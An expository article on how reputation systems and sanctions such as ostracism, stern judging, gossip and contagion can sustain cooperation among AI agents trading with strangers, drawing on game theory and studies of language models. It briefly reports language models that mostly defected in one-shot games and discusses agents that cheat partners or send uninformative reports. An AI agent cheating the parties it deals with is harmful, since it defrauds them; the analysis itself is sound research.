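# Reputation and sanctioning among AI agents in networks

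## Why agents that rarely meet again need third parties to enforce cooperation

Software agents that run on language models can now buy services from one another, often for owners who have no other dealings with each other. Reputation and sanctioning are ways to keep such agents honest. Agents tell each other who cheated, and those who hear of it refuse to deal with the cheat, either temporarily or permanently. Economists and evolutionary biologists developed most of the theory for traders and animals, long before AI agents existed.

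Suppose a purchasing agent needs a customer database cleaned and pays 2 units in advance to a data-cleaning agent it has never dealt with, run by a company it does not know. Clean data would be worth 5 to the buyer, and the work would cost the seller 1 in computing. If the seller does the job, the buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 1. If the seller keeps the money and returns nothing or uncleaned data, the seller gains 2 and the buyer loses 2. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, call this a hold-up problem because a buyer that has already paid can no longer cheat, while the seller gains by reneging. The buyer can refuse to use the seller again, but the seller loses nothing if the buyer was never going to need another database cleaned.

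### What current infrastructure supplies

Three open protocols could handle most of this transaction. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support, handles the exchange between the two agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: a card listing an agent's skills and address, a task, messages about the task, and the artifact the task produces. The buyer does not see the seller's tools, memory, model or plan. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to the tools and data it uses, such as the database in question.

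Payment can go through x402, a protocol for paying over ordinary web requests. The seller's server answers a request with its price, the buyer signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server returns the goods with a confirmation. According to Cloudflare, the buyer needs only a crypto wallet, not an account. A third party called a facilitator may check the payment and submit it to the blockchain, but it does not hold the funds, so it cannot keep the 2 units back until the buyer has looked at the data. x402 covers only how the two sides agree on a payment. As Circle points out, the payment method and the facilitator determine how the money moves, so a developer could add escrow.

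None of these protocols gives the buyer evidence that the seller is honest. Since version 1.0, A2A has had exact rules for signing a card and checking the signature, so the client can check that nobody altered the card in transit. Ghumare stresses that the client must then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, developers are to treat a tool's description of itself as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but the specification does not define how a server earns that trust. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for public registries of agents and of feedback about them. Its stated motivation is that A2A and MCP "don't inherently cover agent discovery and trust".

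In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde doubts that an open system can rely on developers to make every agent honest through training or instruction, because each owner instructs its own agent, and an instruction to give up profit may not last under pressure to perform. Recent language models also show little spontaneous honesty when they play such games once. Six of them averaged 0.072 on Tewolde's scale, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome. If agents start out this way, their reason to cooperate has to come from how they treat each other afterwards.

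### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner a larger benefit $b$; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, an agent's own payoff is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
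| Agent cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 0 |

An agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents that play once will therefore both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 4 each if both cooperated.

The donation game is one half of this. Only the donor makes a choice. It can pay $c$ to give the recipient $b$, or keep its money. The data-cleaning agent is in this position once it has the buyer's 2 units, since it can spend 1 to give the buyer 5 or spend nothing.

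Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study a repeated donation game that suits a market of strangers. In each round, agents are paired at random, one as donor and one as recipient. In the next round they swap roles and get new partners, and no two agents ever meet twice. An endless game would therefore need an endless supply of strangers. The game idealises a market so large that no agent would plan for a second meeting.

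Predicting when donors will give requires two more concepts. The discount factor $\gamma$ measures patience. A payoff in the next round is worth $\gamma$ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away is worth $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. A factor of 0.9 could equally describe an agent that values future payoffs as much as present ones but faces a 10 per cent chance, after every round, that trading stops. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter form, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must remain worth following after every possible history, including those in which an agent has cheated. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came.

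### Why the cheated partner cannot enforce cooperation alone

When the same two agents deal with each other repeatedly, they can enforce cooperation themselves. A supplier gives good service today because it wants the next order. Biologists call this direct reciprocity, meaning that I help you because you helped me. The best-known strategy based on it is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move.

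Agents that never meet again have no incentive to cooperate if nobody else learns what they did. Suppose only the recipient sees the donor's action, and let $V$ be everything the donor expects to earn from the next round onwards. The donor's total is $-c + \gamma V$ if it cooperates now and $\gamma V$ if it defects. Its action can't affect $V$, so defecting earns it exactly $c$ more. This difference doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so a very patient agent defects as readily as an impatient one.

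This argument assumes that a cheated recipient goes on treating everybody else as before. The recipient might instead start to defect on all its later partners, who then do the same to theirs, until one of them defects on the agent that cheated first. This process, called contagion, can matter in a small population where chains of dealings lead back to earlier partners. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, agents always move on to new partners, so the donor need not fear that its defection will come back to it.

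A known last round also destroys cooperation, even if every agent can see everything. Suppose the donation game lasts ten rounds and all agents know it. In round ten, a donor defects because cooperating cannot benefit it later. In round nine, the donor knows that everyone will defect in round ten whatever it does now, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finite game. In practice, this could arise with a contract for a fixed number of jobs, or with an agent whose owner has announced the day it will shut down. An uncertain end does not have this effect, because the reasoning has to start from a known last round.

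### When a public record is enough

If the game continues without a known end and every agent can see every past action, agents can practise indirect reciprocity, in which one agent helps another because the other has helped others before. A buyer that checks a seller's ratings on an online marketplace is relying on indirect reciprocity.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a simple strategy. A donor cooperates as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection everybody defects for good. A donor that defects under this strategy gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. A donor that cooperates pays $c$ now, receives $b$ in the next round, pays $c$ again in the round after, and so on:

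$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

The right-hand side comes from taking the terms two at a time. Each cycle of giving and then receiving is worth $\gamma b - c$ at the moment it begins, and a new cycle begins every two rounds. For any $\gamma$ below 1 the denominator is positive, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting exactly when $\gamma b \geq c$, or

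$$\gamma \geq \frac{c}{b}.$$

In words, the help an agent will receive next round, marked down for the wait, must be worth at least what it gives now.

With $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, the threshold is 0.2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the cooperative stream at $(2.5 - 1)/0.75 = 2$, against 0 for defecting, so it cooperates. At a discount factor of 0.1, the stream is worth about −0.51, so the agent does better to defect. Most traders would meet a threshold of 0.2, but the threshold depends on $b$ and $c$. If $b$ were only 1.25 and $c$ were still 1, it would be 0.8. Whether an agent cooperates also depends on how often it trades, since its discount factor will be lower when rounds are a year apart than when they are a minute apart.

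The threshold is the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides act in every round. An agent that always cooperates earns $b - c$ per round, worth $(b - c)/(1 - \gamma)$ in total, while one that defects earns $b$ once and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when $\gamma \geq c/b$.

The data-cleaning agent differs in that it always sells and never takes its turn as recipient. It has a reason to stay honest because later buyers would pay it a price $p$. If it delivers every time, it earns $(p - c)/(1 - \gamma)$. If it cheats once and every later buyer avoids it, it earns only $p$. It therefore stays honest when $\gamma \geq c/p$. At a price of 2 and a cost of 1, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.5. If competition pushed the price down to 1.10, $\gamma$ would have to be at least about 0.91. A seller on thin margins has little future profit to lose, so buyers who insist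 on the lowest price weaken its incentive to deliver.

Making every agent defect permanently because one cheated is drastic. The threshold is the same if donors refuse to help only those recipients with a defection on record. But the agents then need a rule for whether such a refusal is itself a defection, and a list of past actions does not provide one.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If all other agents defect whatever the record shows, a donor that cooperates loses 1 and gains nothing in later rounds, so its best reply is to defect too. Universal defection is therefore also an equilibrium, for every value of the discount factor. The payoffs don't determine which of the two outcomes a population reaches. That depends on what its members expect of each other, and agents from different owners may have no common basis for those expectations.

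### Who learns of a defection

The results so far cover two extremes of information, with the same payoffs in both. When information is private, only the two agents who dealt with each other know what happened, and strangers defect however patient they are. When information is public, every agent sees every action, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium once $\gamma$ reaches $c/b$.

In most networks, an agent would see its own dealings and hear about others from its neighbours, the agents that can send it messages directly. A report on a cheating seller has to travel from neighbour to neighbour, and it may arrive late or garbled, or not at all. Any partner that has not yet heard the report will treat the seller as honest, so the seller can cheat it too.

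Zhu and colleagues examine an easier case in which the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor to the whole population. They show that the threshold stays at $c/b$ if recipients tell the truth, but their argument that recipients would do so is rather weak. In their model, an agent's later income depends on what others report about it, not on what it reports about them, so it neither loses nor gains by being truthful. The argument would fail if sending a report reduced an agent's income even slightly, or if a recipient could benefit from lying. If every recipient lies, cooperation collapses even though the channel works perfectly.

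### Bilateral and community enforcement compared

A small example from Ali and Miller shows how much third parties add. Ann, Bob and Carol each trade with the other two. Each pair meets at random times, on average $\lambda$ times a week, and the two partners choose the size of the job they take on, which is the stake $\phi$. If both cooperate, each earns $\phi$. An agent that defects on a cooperating partner earns an extra $\phi^2$, so the temptation to defect grows faster than the job. Time is continuous, so a discount rate $r$ replaces the discount factor, and a higher rate means a less patient agent. If both partners keep cooperating, their future trade is worth $\lambda\phi/r$ to each of them.

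Suppose each pair meets about once a week ($\lambda = 1$) and the discount rate $r$ is 0.1 per week, so that a payoff a week away counts for roughly 90 per cent of one today. If Ann cheats Bob on a job with a stake of 15, she gains an extra 225.

If Ann cheats Bob under bilateral enforcement, only Bob stops cooperating with her. She loses a relationship worth $15/0.1 = 150$, which is less than she gains by cheating. Under community enforcement, Carol also stops cooperating with Ann, although Ann never wronged her. Ann then loses 300, which is more than she gains. Bob's retaliation alone can protect stakes up to $\lambda/r = 10$, and Carol's help raises that limit to $2\lambda/r = 20$.

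In a larger population where each agent has $n$ partners, Ali and Miller find that the ceiling rises to $n\lambda/r$ if everyone knows everything. This matters most for agents that seldom meet the same partner. If a given pair meets only once in a hundred weeks, so that $\lambda = 0.01$, retaliation by the cheated partner alone protects a stake of at most 0.1. If Ann has 200 such partners and all of them would stop dealing with her after she cheated one, the ceiling returns to 20.

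These higher ceilings hold only if Ann's other partners know what she did. Carol sees only her own dealings with Ann, so she can't punish Ann for defrauding Bob unless she hears about it.

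## Reputation: how past actions become a standing

Suppose Carol hears that Ann cheated Bob, and she refuses to help Ann. Dave sees the refusal. He may have to deal with Carol himself, so he has to decide whether she is an honest agent punishing a cheat or just another cheat. He uses an assessment rule, which turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. If his rule gives Carol a bad reputation for punishing Ann, she will lose Dave's help later, so she may prefer not to punish Ann.

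### Four assessment rules

Many rules use only two facts about a donation: what the donor did, and whether the recipient had a good reputation at the time. That leaves four cases, so Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, write a rule as four probabilities of judging the donor good:

$$d = (d_{GC},\ d_{GD},\ d_{BC},\ d_{BD})$$

The first letter stands for the recipient's reputation (good or bad) and the second for the donor's action (cooperate or defect). If $d_{BD}$ is 0.7, for example, a donor that defects against a bad recipient has a 70 per cent chance of getting a good reputation. In the four rules below, every entry is 0 or 1.

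The table shows Carol's total payoff over the two rounds under each rule. Helping lowers her payoff by 1, and if she has a good reputation she will receive 5 in the next round. Her discount factor is 0.5, so that 5 is worth 2.5 to her now.

| Assessment rule | $d$ | Carol refuses Ann | Carol helps Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | (1, 0, 1, 0) | bad, 0 | good, 1.5 |
| Simple standing | (1, 0, 1, 1) | good, 2.5 | good, 1.5 |
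| Shunning | (1, 0, 0, 0) | bad, 0 | bad, −1 |
| Stern judging | (1, 0, 0, 1) | good, 2.5 | bad, −1 |

Under image scoring, Dave looks only at the action. Carol refused Ann, so he scores Carol as bad, even though Ann is a cheat. Carol does better to help Ann and keep her good score. But if everyone reasons like this, Ann loses nothing by having cheated Bob. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) point out in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that researchers have long suspected image scoring of being unstable for this reason. And if Carol does punish Ann, the next donor will refuse Carol and lose its own good score, so one act of cheating can leave a chain of honest agents with bad scores.

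Shunning has a different fault. Carol has good reason to refuse Ann, since helping would lower her payoff by 1 and gain her nothing. But Shunning counts only helping a good agent as good, so Carol gets a bad reputation merely because the draw paired her with Ann.

Carol's refusal is justified under both simple standing and stern judging. An agent that helps a cheat keeps its good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging.

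Pires and colleagues calculated how much cooperation each rule would support in a population of 100 agents. In their model, the recipient gains five times what the donor gives up, agents make mistakes 1 per cent of the time when they act and when they assess, and all agents share the same opinion of one another. An agent may always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only with agents in good standing, and agents tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Donors cooperate in about 96 per cent of interactions under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Stern judging probably supports more cooperation than simple standing because it also penalises agents that help everyone. Under simple standing those agents can multiply, and defectors can then exploit them.

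### The leading eight

An observer could also take the donor's own previous reputation into account. The observer then has eight cases to judge, which allows $2^8 = 256$ assessment rules. A donor that looks at both its own and the recipient's reputation can follow any of $2^4 = 16$ rules for acting. Pairing each assessment rule with each rule for acting gives 4,096 strategies. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched them in the 2000s and found eight that maintain cooperation, now known as the leading eight.

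According to Hilbe and colleagues, all of the "leading eight" social norms give a donor a good reputation for helping a good recipient and a bad one for refusing a good recipient. The norms differ on how to treat bad recipients, but none of them judges by the action alone, which excludes image scoring. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's previous reputation.

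When all information is public, a population that uses one of the leading eight rules cooperates fully and no other rule can invade it, as Murase and Hilbe (2023) recall in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses algebra to work out which rules are stable when agents make errors, and its conditions reproduce the leading eight.

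Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model relies on a strong assumption. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, a central authority in effect assigns each reputation, and the whole population adopts it. A public registry of feedback would not be enough to produce this agreement. Hilbe and colleagues note that people who read the same information on an online platform still weigh it differently. Agents with different owners could easily do the same.

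### Judging from a few past actions

An agent may not have access to anybody's reputation, only to limited evidence of a partner's past actions. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with strangers after seeing a random sample of $k$ of the partner's past actions. They scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets $1 + g$, and the cooperator gets $-l$. A small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of the payoff, which is a realistic assumption for a market in which some agents will have bugs.

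If $g < l$ and agents see at least two actions, full cooperation can be an equilibrium. There is essentially one way to support it:

- an agent that sees no defections in the sample cooperates;
- an agent that sees exactly one defection defects with some probability between 0 and 1;
- an agent that sees two or more defections defects.

In a sample of five dealings, an agent that cheats half the time shows two or more defections about 81 per cent of the time and none only 3 per cent of the time. An agent that cheats in one dealing out of ten shows no defections 59 per cent of the time, so infrequent cheating is much harder to detect.

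The condition $g < l$ means that defecting brings a larger bonus against a defector than against a cooperator. Defecting also lowers an agent's expected future payoff, because future partners may find the defection in their samples, and this loss is the same whoever the current partner is. An agent therefore does best to cooperate with a partner that looks honest and defect on one that looks dishonest. If $g > l$, the bonus is larger against cooperators, so an agent has most reason to defect on partners with clean records. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal defection is then the only equilibrium, however many actions agents can see. Their proof needs the small fraction of fixed-strategy agents, which also break contagion.

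The prisoner's dilemma with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$ is exactly on the boundary, because dividing its payoffs by 4 gives $g = l = 0.25$. A small change in the payoffs could therefore determine whether records of past actions are useful.

Leaving some actions out of the record can help sustain cooperation. Heller and Mohlin show that if the sample includes what the partner did to cooperators but not what it did to defectors, cooperation can be an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. An agent can then punish a cheat without any later partner seeing it, which removes Carol's difficulty under image scoring. However, whoever filters the record would have to know which partners had defected. When outsiders can see only that a dealing ended in a dispute, and not who was at fault, cooperation requires $g < (l+1)/2$.

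### How one mistake divides opinion

Observers who use the same rule can still reach different verdicts. Suppose nobody has cheated, everybody has a good reputation, and all agents use stern judging.

1. Bob helps Ann. Dave sees this correctly, but Carol misreads it as a refusal, perhaps because a confirmation went missing. Carol now thinks Bob is bad, and Dave thinks he is good.
2. Carol draws Bob as her recipient and refuses him. By her own lights she is punishing a cheat. Dave sees her refuse a good agent and gives her a bad reputation.
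3. Dave draws Carol and refuses her. Ann missed step 2 and still thinks well of Carol, so she gives Dave a bad reputation.

Bob, Carol and Dave now each have a bad reputation with somebody, although all three followed the rule. The same chain can occur under simple standing. Stern judging adds a second way for disagreement to spread, because an agent that helps Carol will look bad to Dave. Under image scoring the chain is shorter, because Carol looks bad to everyone who saw her refuse, whatever they think of Bob.

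The equations of Pires and colleagues make it possible to compare the rules. Imagine a population in which observers form their opinions independently and on average rate 10 per cent of agents as bad. Donors help exactly those recipients they think are good, and nobody makes further errors. After the next round of donations, observers will rate the following share of donors as bad:

| Assessment rule | If all opinions are shared | If opinions are private |
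|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 10% | 10% |
| Simple standing | 0% | 9% |
| Shunning | 10% | 19% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 18% |

Simple standing and stern judging both clear up the damage at once when opinions are shared, but stern judging makes it worse when opinions are private. Under stern judging, a donor looks bad whenever it and the observer disagree about the recipient, which happens with probability $2x(1-x)$ if a share $x$ of opinions are bad. Starting from 1 per cent, the share roughly doubles at first, to 2, 4, 7 and 14 per cent, and finally settles at 50, where a reputation is no more informative than a coin toss. A cheat that never helps anyone then also looks good half the time, because the observer thinks the recipient it refused was bad.

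Hilbe and colleagues simulated all the leading eight with private opinions. In each simulation, 30 agents used one of the eight, 30 always cooperated and 30 always defected. Agents observed 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. After two million interactions, the stern judges were rating everybody at random, as the arithmetic predicts. Agents using simple standing did better but still rated 31 per cent of the pure defectors as good, because under this rule a defector does nothing wrong by refusing another defector.

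In a further set of simulations, 50 agents could copy more profitable strategies. Stern judging almost disappeared, and agents used simple standing only 0.5 per cent of the time. Only a rule called consistent standing clearly succeeded, and agents used it 89 per cent of the time. It resembles stern judging, except that a bad agent that meets another bad agent gains a good reputation by helping rather than refusing. Even so, cooperation rarely rose above 65 per cent. A population that uses consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before it finishes. Readmitting agents that were excluded by mistake is another way to repair such errors.

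### How much gossip restores agreement

The agents in these simulations never share their opinions of each other. Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) added a gossip stage to a model of this kind. Agents play donation games, judge what they saw, and then copy opinions from each other, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle. The duration of gossip determines how much agents agree, from private opinions with no gossip to full agreement with endless gossip. They derived the minimum duration needed to stabilise cooperation, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) reaches the same result from a more general theory.

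Pires and colleagues use a version in which gossip lasts for a duration $t$, the number of rounds of copying divided by the number of agents. Gossip multiplies the share of pairs that disagree about a third agent by $e^{-t}$. This makes opinions more alike but no more accurate, since half of the disagreements that disappear end with both agents thinking badly of the third.

It is possible to work out from this how much gossip stern judging would need if errors were very rare. The share of bad opinions now goes from $x$ to $2x(1-x)e^{-t}$ in each round. For small $t$ it settles where the share of good opinions is $r = e^t/2$. An honest agent then earns $(b - c)r$ per round, because it receives help with probability $r$ and gives it with probability $r$. A cheat looks good whenever the agent it turned away looks bad, so it earns $b(1-r)$. Honesty pays better when

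$$r > \frac{b}{2b - c}, \quad \text{or} \quad t > \ln\frac{2b}{2b-c}.$$

With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, the threshold for $t$ is about 0.105, or 11 rounds of copying among 100 agents. But only 56 per cent of donations take place at that point. The disagreement disappears only when $t$ reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which takes about 70 rounds. So a little gossip can make cheating unprofitable while still leaving many honest agents without help.

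Gossip may also stay within separate groups. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into equal groups, each with its own shared opinions, where the benefit of helping is twice the cost. As the number of groups rises, the average reputation falls. Under shunning and stern judging, it can fall far enough for cheats to start spreading, although cooperation under stern judging withstands more groups if agents interact mainly within their own group. Under simple standing, cooperation stays stable with any number of groups.

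Simple standing does better in the model with groups than in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations because it faces different conditions in each. In the model with groups, it has to keep a few defectors out of a population that already cooperates. Hilbe and colleagues also let defectors take over, and simple standing then has trouble displacing them because they earn good reputations by refusing each other. Simple standing might therefore work well in an agent market that starts out cooperative, but a market that starts out full of cheats would probably need a different rule. In both models any two agents can meet, whereas *Gossip Agents* (2026) studies opinions that spread over a network whose links change.

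### How language models judge donors

An agent that runs on a language model can judge others without a programmed assessment rule. Pires and colleagues tested which rules 21 language models use in effect. They wrote 43,200 short prompts in which one person helps or refuses to help another, for example with money or food. Each prompt gives the recipient's previous reputation and asks whether the donor is now good or bad. The prompts vary the wording, the situation, and the two people's names. The four probabilities in a model's rule are its shares of "good" answers for each combination of the donor's action and the recipient's reputation.

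Every model except the small Llama 2 7B broadly agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. Most models also approved of helping a bad person but differed over refusing, which puts them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

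Pires and colleagues put these rules into their population model, assuming that everybody adopts the verdicts of a single language model. When opinions were public, most of the rules led to cooperation in between 50 and 75 per cent of interactions, and Llama 3.3 70B did best. When opinions were private, Llama did worst of those compared, and cooperation fell almost to zero, as one would expect from stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose rule was close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation but lost little of it when opinions became private. GPT-4o's rule looked close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a good recipient, which was enough to keep cooperation low.

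Nearly all the models gave somewhat different verdicts depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. The situation mattered even more, so a seller's reputation could depend on how somebody described the job. When Pires and colleagues told four of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four shifted their verdicts towards image scoring. That shift would help if opinions were private, but if they were public, it would do more harm than good in a model that started near simple standing.

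These results come from models of early 2025 or before, and versions within one family differed so much that we can infer little about current models from the figures. The prompts also describe people in need, not software agents that trade with each other, and they allow only a one-word verdict, whereas agents could exchange reasons. But the results show that two agents running on different models could see the same refusal, know the same facts, and still disagree about it, so a disagreement like Carol and Dave's can start without an error of perception.

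### Rules that agents learn

Agents could also learn an assessment rule through trial and error. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 learning agents on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In their method, called LR2, every agent trains two small neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, and the other rates the neighbours. The ratings affect what each agent tries to maximise. If $P$ is an agent's average rating, between 0 and 1, and $r_{\text{env}}$ is its payoff from the game, it learns from the reward

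$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{env}} + (1 - \beta)\, P\, r_{\text{env}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the payoff counts regardless of reputation. The network that does the rating learns to give ratings that make the neighbours behave in ways profitable to its owner, and it pays a penalty for disagreeing with others who rate the same agent.

In a game where a lone defector gets 1.3 and its victim −0.3, LR2 agents ended up cooperating 98 per cent of the time. Agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions never cooperated, nor did agents that could see ratings but learned from the ordinary payoff. In an easier game, with payoffs of 1.1 and −0.1, seeing the ratings was enough for 95 per cent cooperation. A small penalty for disagreement worked best. When agreement counted as much as an agent's own payoff, cooperation fell in the hardest games.

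So in the harder game, the change to the reward made the difference. An owner who only wants its agent to earn money has no obvious reason to train it on a reward that falls when its rating falls. The grid also helps, because agents keep the same four neighbours and cooperators can form clusters that defectors find hard to break into, but strangers in an open market have neither advantage.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out another problem with the reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and an agent gives up 1 to help a partner that gives nothing back. The agent registers a loss of 1 if its rating is 1, but only 0.5 if its rating is 0. A good reputation therefore increases the loss from being cheated, which discourages cooperation early in training, when agents are often cheated.

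Their own method, COOPER, does not change the game's payoffs. Each agent has one module that combines its neighbours' opinions, another that revises an opinion after a direct interaction, and a policy that acts on the result. All three learn together from the payoffs, but the designers also help by adding a term that pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours'.

Song and colleagues tested ten agents at a time and ran each experiment six times. COOPER agents learned to cooperate with each other in donation games on several kinds of network, and cooperated more than LR2 agents did. Removing the module for neighbours' opinions reduced cooperation significantly, and cooperation never emerged without the module for direct experience. Agents can't learn anything true from each other's opinions if none of those opinions is based on actual dealings.

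The rules that emerged do not resemble the leading eight. On a network where every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to defect on partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected on. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs behaved similarly, while agents with few links almost always cooperated. Song and colleagues present this as flexibility, but the agents may merely have adapted to each other. High cooperation among agents that trained together is weak evidence that their rule would deter a newcomer that cheats.

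Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, turn the problem round and put a single learner into a population whose rules are already fixed. The difficulty is that the learner's reward for helping reaches it by a long detour. Its contribution $a$ affects the signal $\sigma$ that the recipient publishes about it, the signal affects its score $s$, and the score affects the contribution $a'$ that a later donor makes to it. If only one later donor reads the score, contributing a little more is worthwhile when

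$$b \cdot \frac{\partial a'}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma} \cdot \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a} > c.$$

With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, the product of the three derivatives must exceed 0.2, the same ratio $c/b$ that sets the threshold for patience when all actions are public. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to learn this link from the rewards that follow each action. In Lin and colleagues' method, the learner instead models how every other agent acts and rates, using only public observations, and then calculates the derivatives through the whole chain.

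In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, the learner chooses whom to help and what signals to send about others. Some of the other agents always defect, and the rest cooperate more when their own and their partner's reputations are both high. The learner reached 99 per cent of the payoff that full cooperation would bring, while LR2 and a standard algorithm called TD3 ended up giving almost nothing to anybody. LR2's 98 per cent cooperation on the grid therefore seems to depend on all the agents learning by the same method, which nobody can count on when the agents have different owners. Lin and colleagues' learner has the easier task in one respect, since the agents around it never change their rules in response.

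Agents in the main experiment could meet the same partner repeatedly. When Lin and colleagues allowed each pair to meet only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79 per cent of the full-cooperation level. The learner still used reputation to choose whom to help, but it sent the same signal about every donor, whatever the donor had done. The gradient that trained its signals had shrunk to a fifth of its former size. An agent that will not deal with a donor again gains very little by reporting on it accurately.

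## Sanctions: whom they hit and who pays for them

An agent that learns of a defection still has to act on it. Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, list six kinds of sanction for breaking a norm: automatic, guilt, shame, informational, bilateral-costly and multilateral-costly. Guilt and shame work inside the offender, so nobody can count on them in a software agent built by a stranger. Two things matter most about sanctions that other agents impose: whether they harm only the culprit, and how much the punisher loses by imposing them.

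| Sanction | Whom it hits | What the punisher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Everyone the punisher meets afterwards | Trade with honest partners |
| Ostracism | The culprit | Whatever the culprit would have contributed |
| Costly punishment, such as a fine | The culprit | A direct payment |
| Punishment by a specialised enforcer | The culprit | Nothing, since the enforcer pays |

### Contagion, for when nobody can name the culprit

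Ostracism works only if agents can recognise the culprit. If a platform hides its users' names, a cheated agent knows only that somebody cheated it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that cooperation can survive even when each agent knows nothing beyond its own experience. The sanction in this case is contagion, in which any agent that has met a defection defects on everyone afterwards.

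Suppose eight agents pair up at random in every round and play the prisoner's dilemma with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$.

1. In round one, Ann defects on Bob and the other six agents cooperate. There are now two defectors, because Bob will defect from here on and so will Ann.
2. In round two, Ann and Bob meet each other with probability 1/7, and the number stays at two. Otherwise each of them defects on a new partner, and the number rises to four. The expected number is $2 \times \frac{1}{7} + 4 \times \frac{6}{7} \approx 3.7$.
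3. After round three, the expected number is about 5.9. Sooner or later all eight agents defect, and they never stop.

Ann earns 5 from every partner that still cooperates, but she finds fewer and fewer of them. Adding up her expected earnings over all possible pairings shows that she gains by cheating unless her discount factor is at least about 0.52. With a public record, the threshold was only 0.2. Contagion is a weaker deterrent because the punishment takes several rounds to reach her.

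It also depends on Bob being willing to pass the defection on. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that an agent who was cheated in the first round knows that at most one other agent is defecting, so Bob's next partner will probably cooperate with him. If Bob defects, that partner will start defecting too and help to end the cooperation that Bob still benefits from. At a discount factor of 0.9, Bob can expect a payoff of about 8.6 if he defects from round two onwards, and about 9.0 if he cooperates once more before defecting.

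In this group of eight, Bob punishes only if his discount factor is below about 0.74. So contagion holds for discount factors between roughly 0.52 and 0.74, and it fails among very patient agents because they care too much about preserving the remaining cooperation. Kandori solved this by assuming that cooperating with a defector causes a large loss, so Bob would not risk it. But Pei notes that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

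In 1994, Glenn Ellison found a better solution, a milder punishment. After each round, a public random signal may trigger an amnesty, after which all agents cooperate again. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the chance of an amnesty is 30 per cent, the punishment affects an agent's incentives as much as an endless one would at a discount factor of $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. That is within the workable range, so Ann is deterred and Bob is willing to punish.

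Ellison also found a way to do without the public signal. The agents treat the rounds as four separate games, with rounds 1, 5, 9, ... in the first, rounds 2, 6, 10, ... in the second, and so on. A defection in one game has no effect on the others. Each game's rounds are four apart, so its effective discount factor is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, again inside the range.

### What errors do to contagion

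In Kandori's version, a single error has the same effect as a deliberate fraud. If eight agents each defect by mistake once in a thousand rounds on average, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one will do so within the first hundred rounds, and cooperation then breaks down permanently. Ellison's amnesty restores cooperation if errors are rare and independent. In the version with separate games, cooperation still breaks down eventually, although patient agents may gain most of its benefits before then. Agents that defect in every round are harder to handle, because after an amnesty the others may have no reason to expect cooperation.

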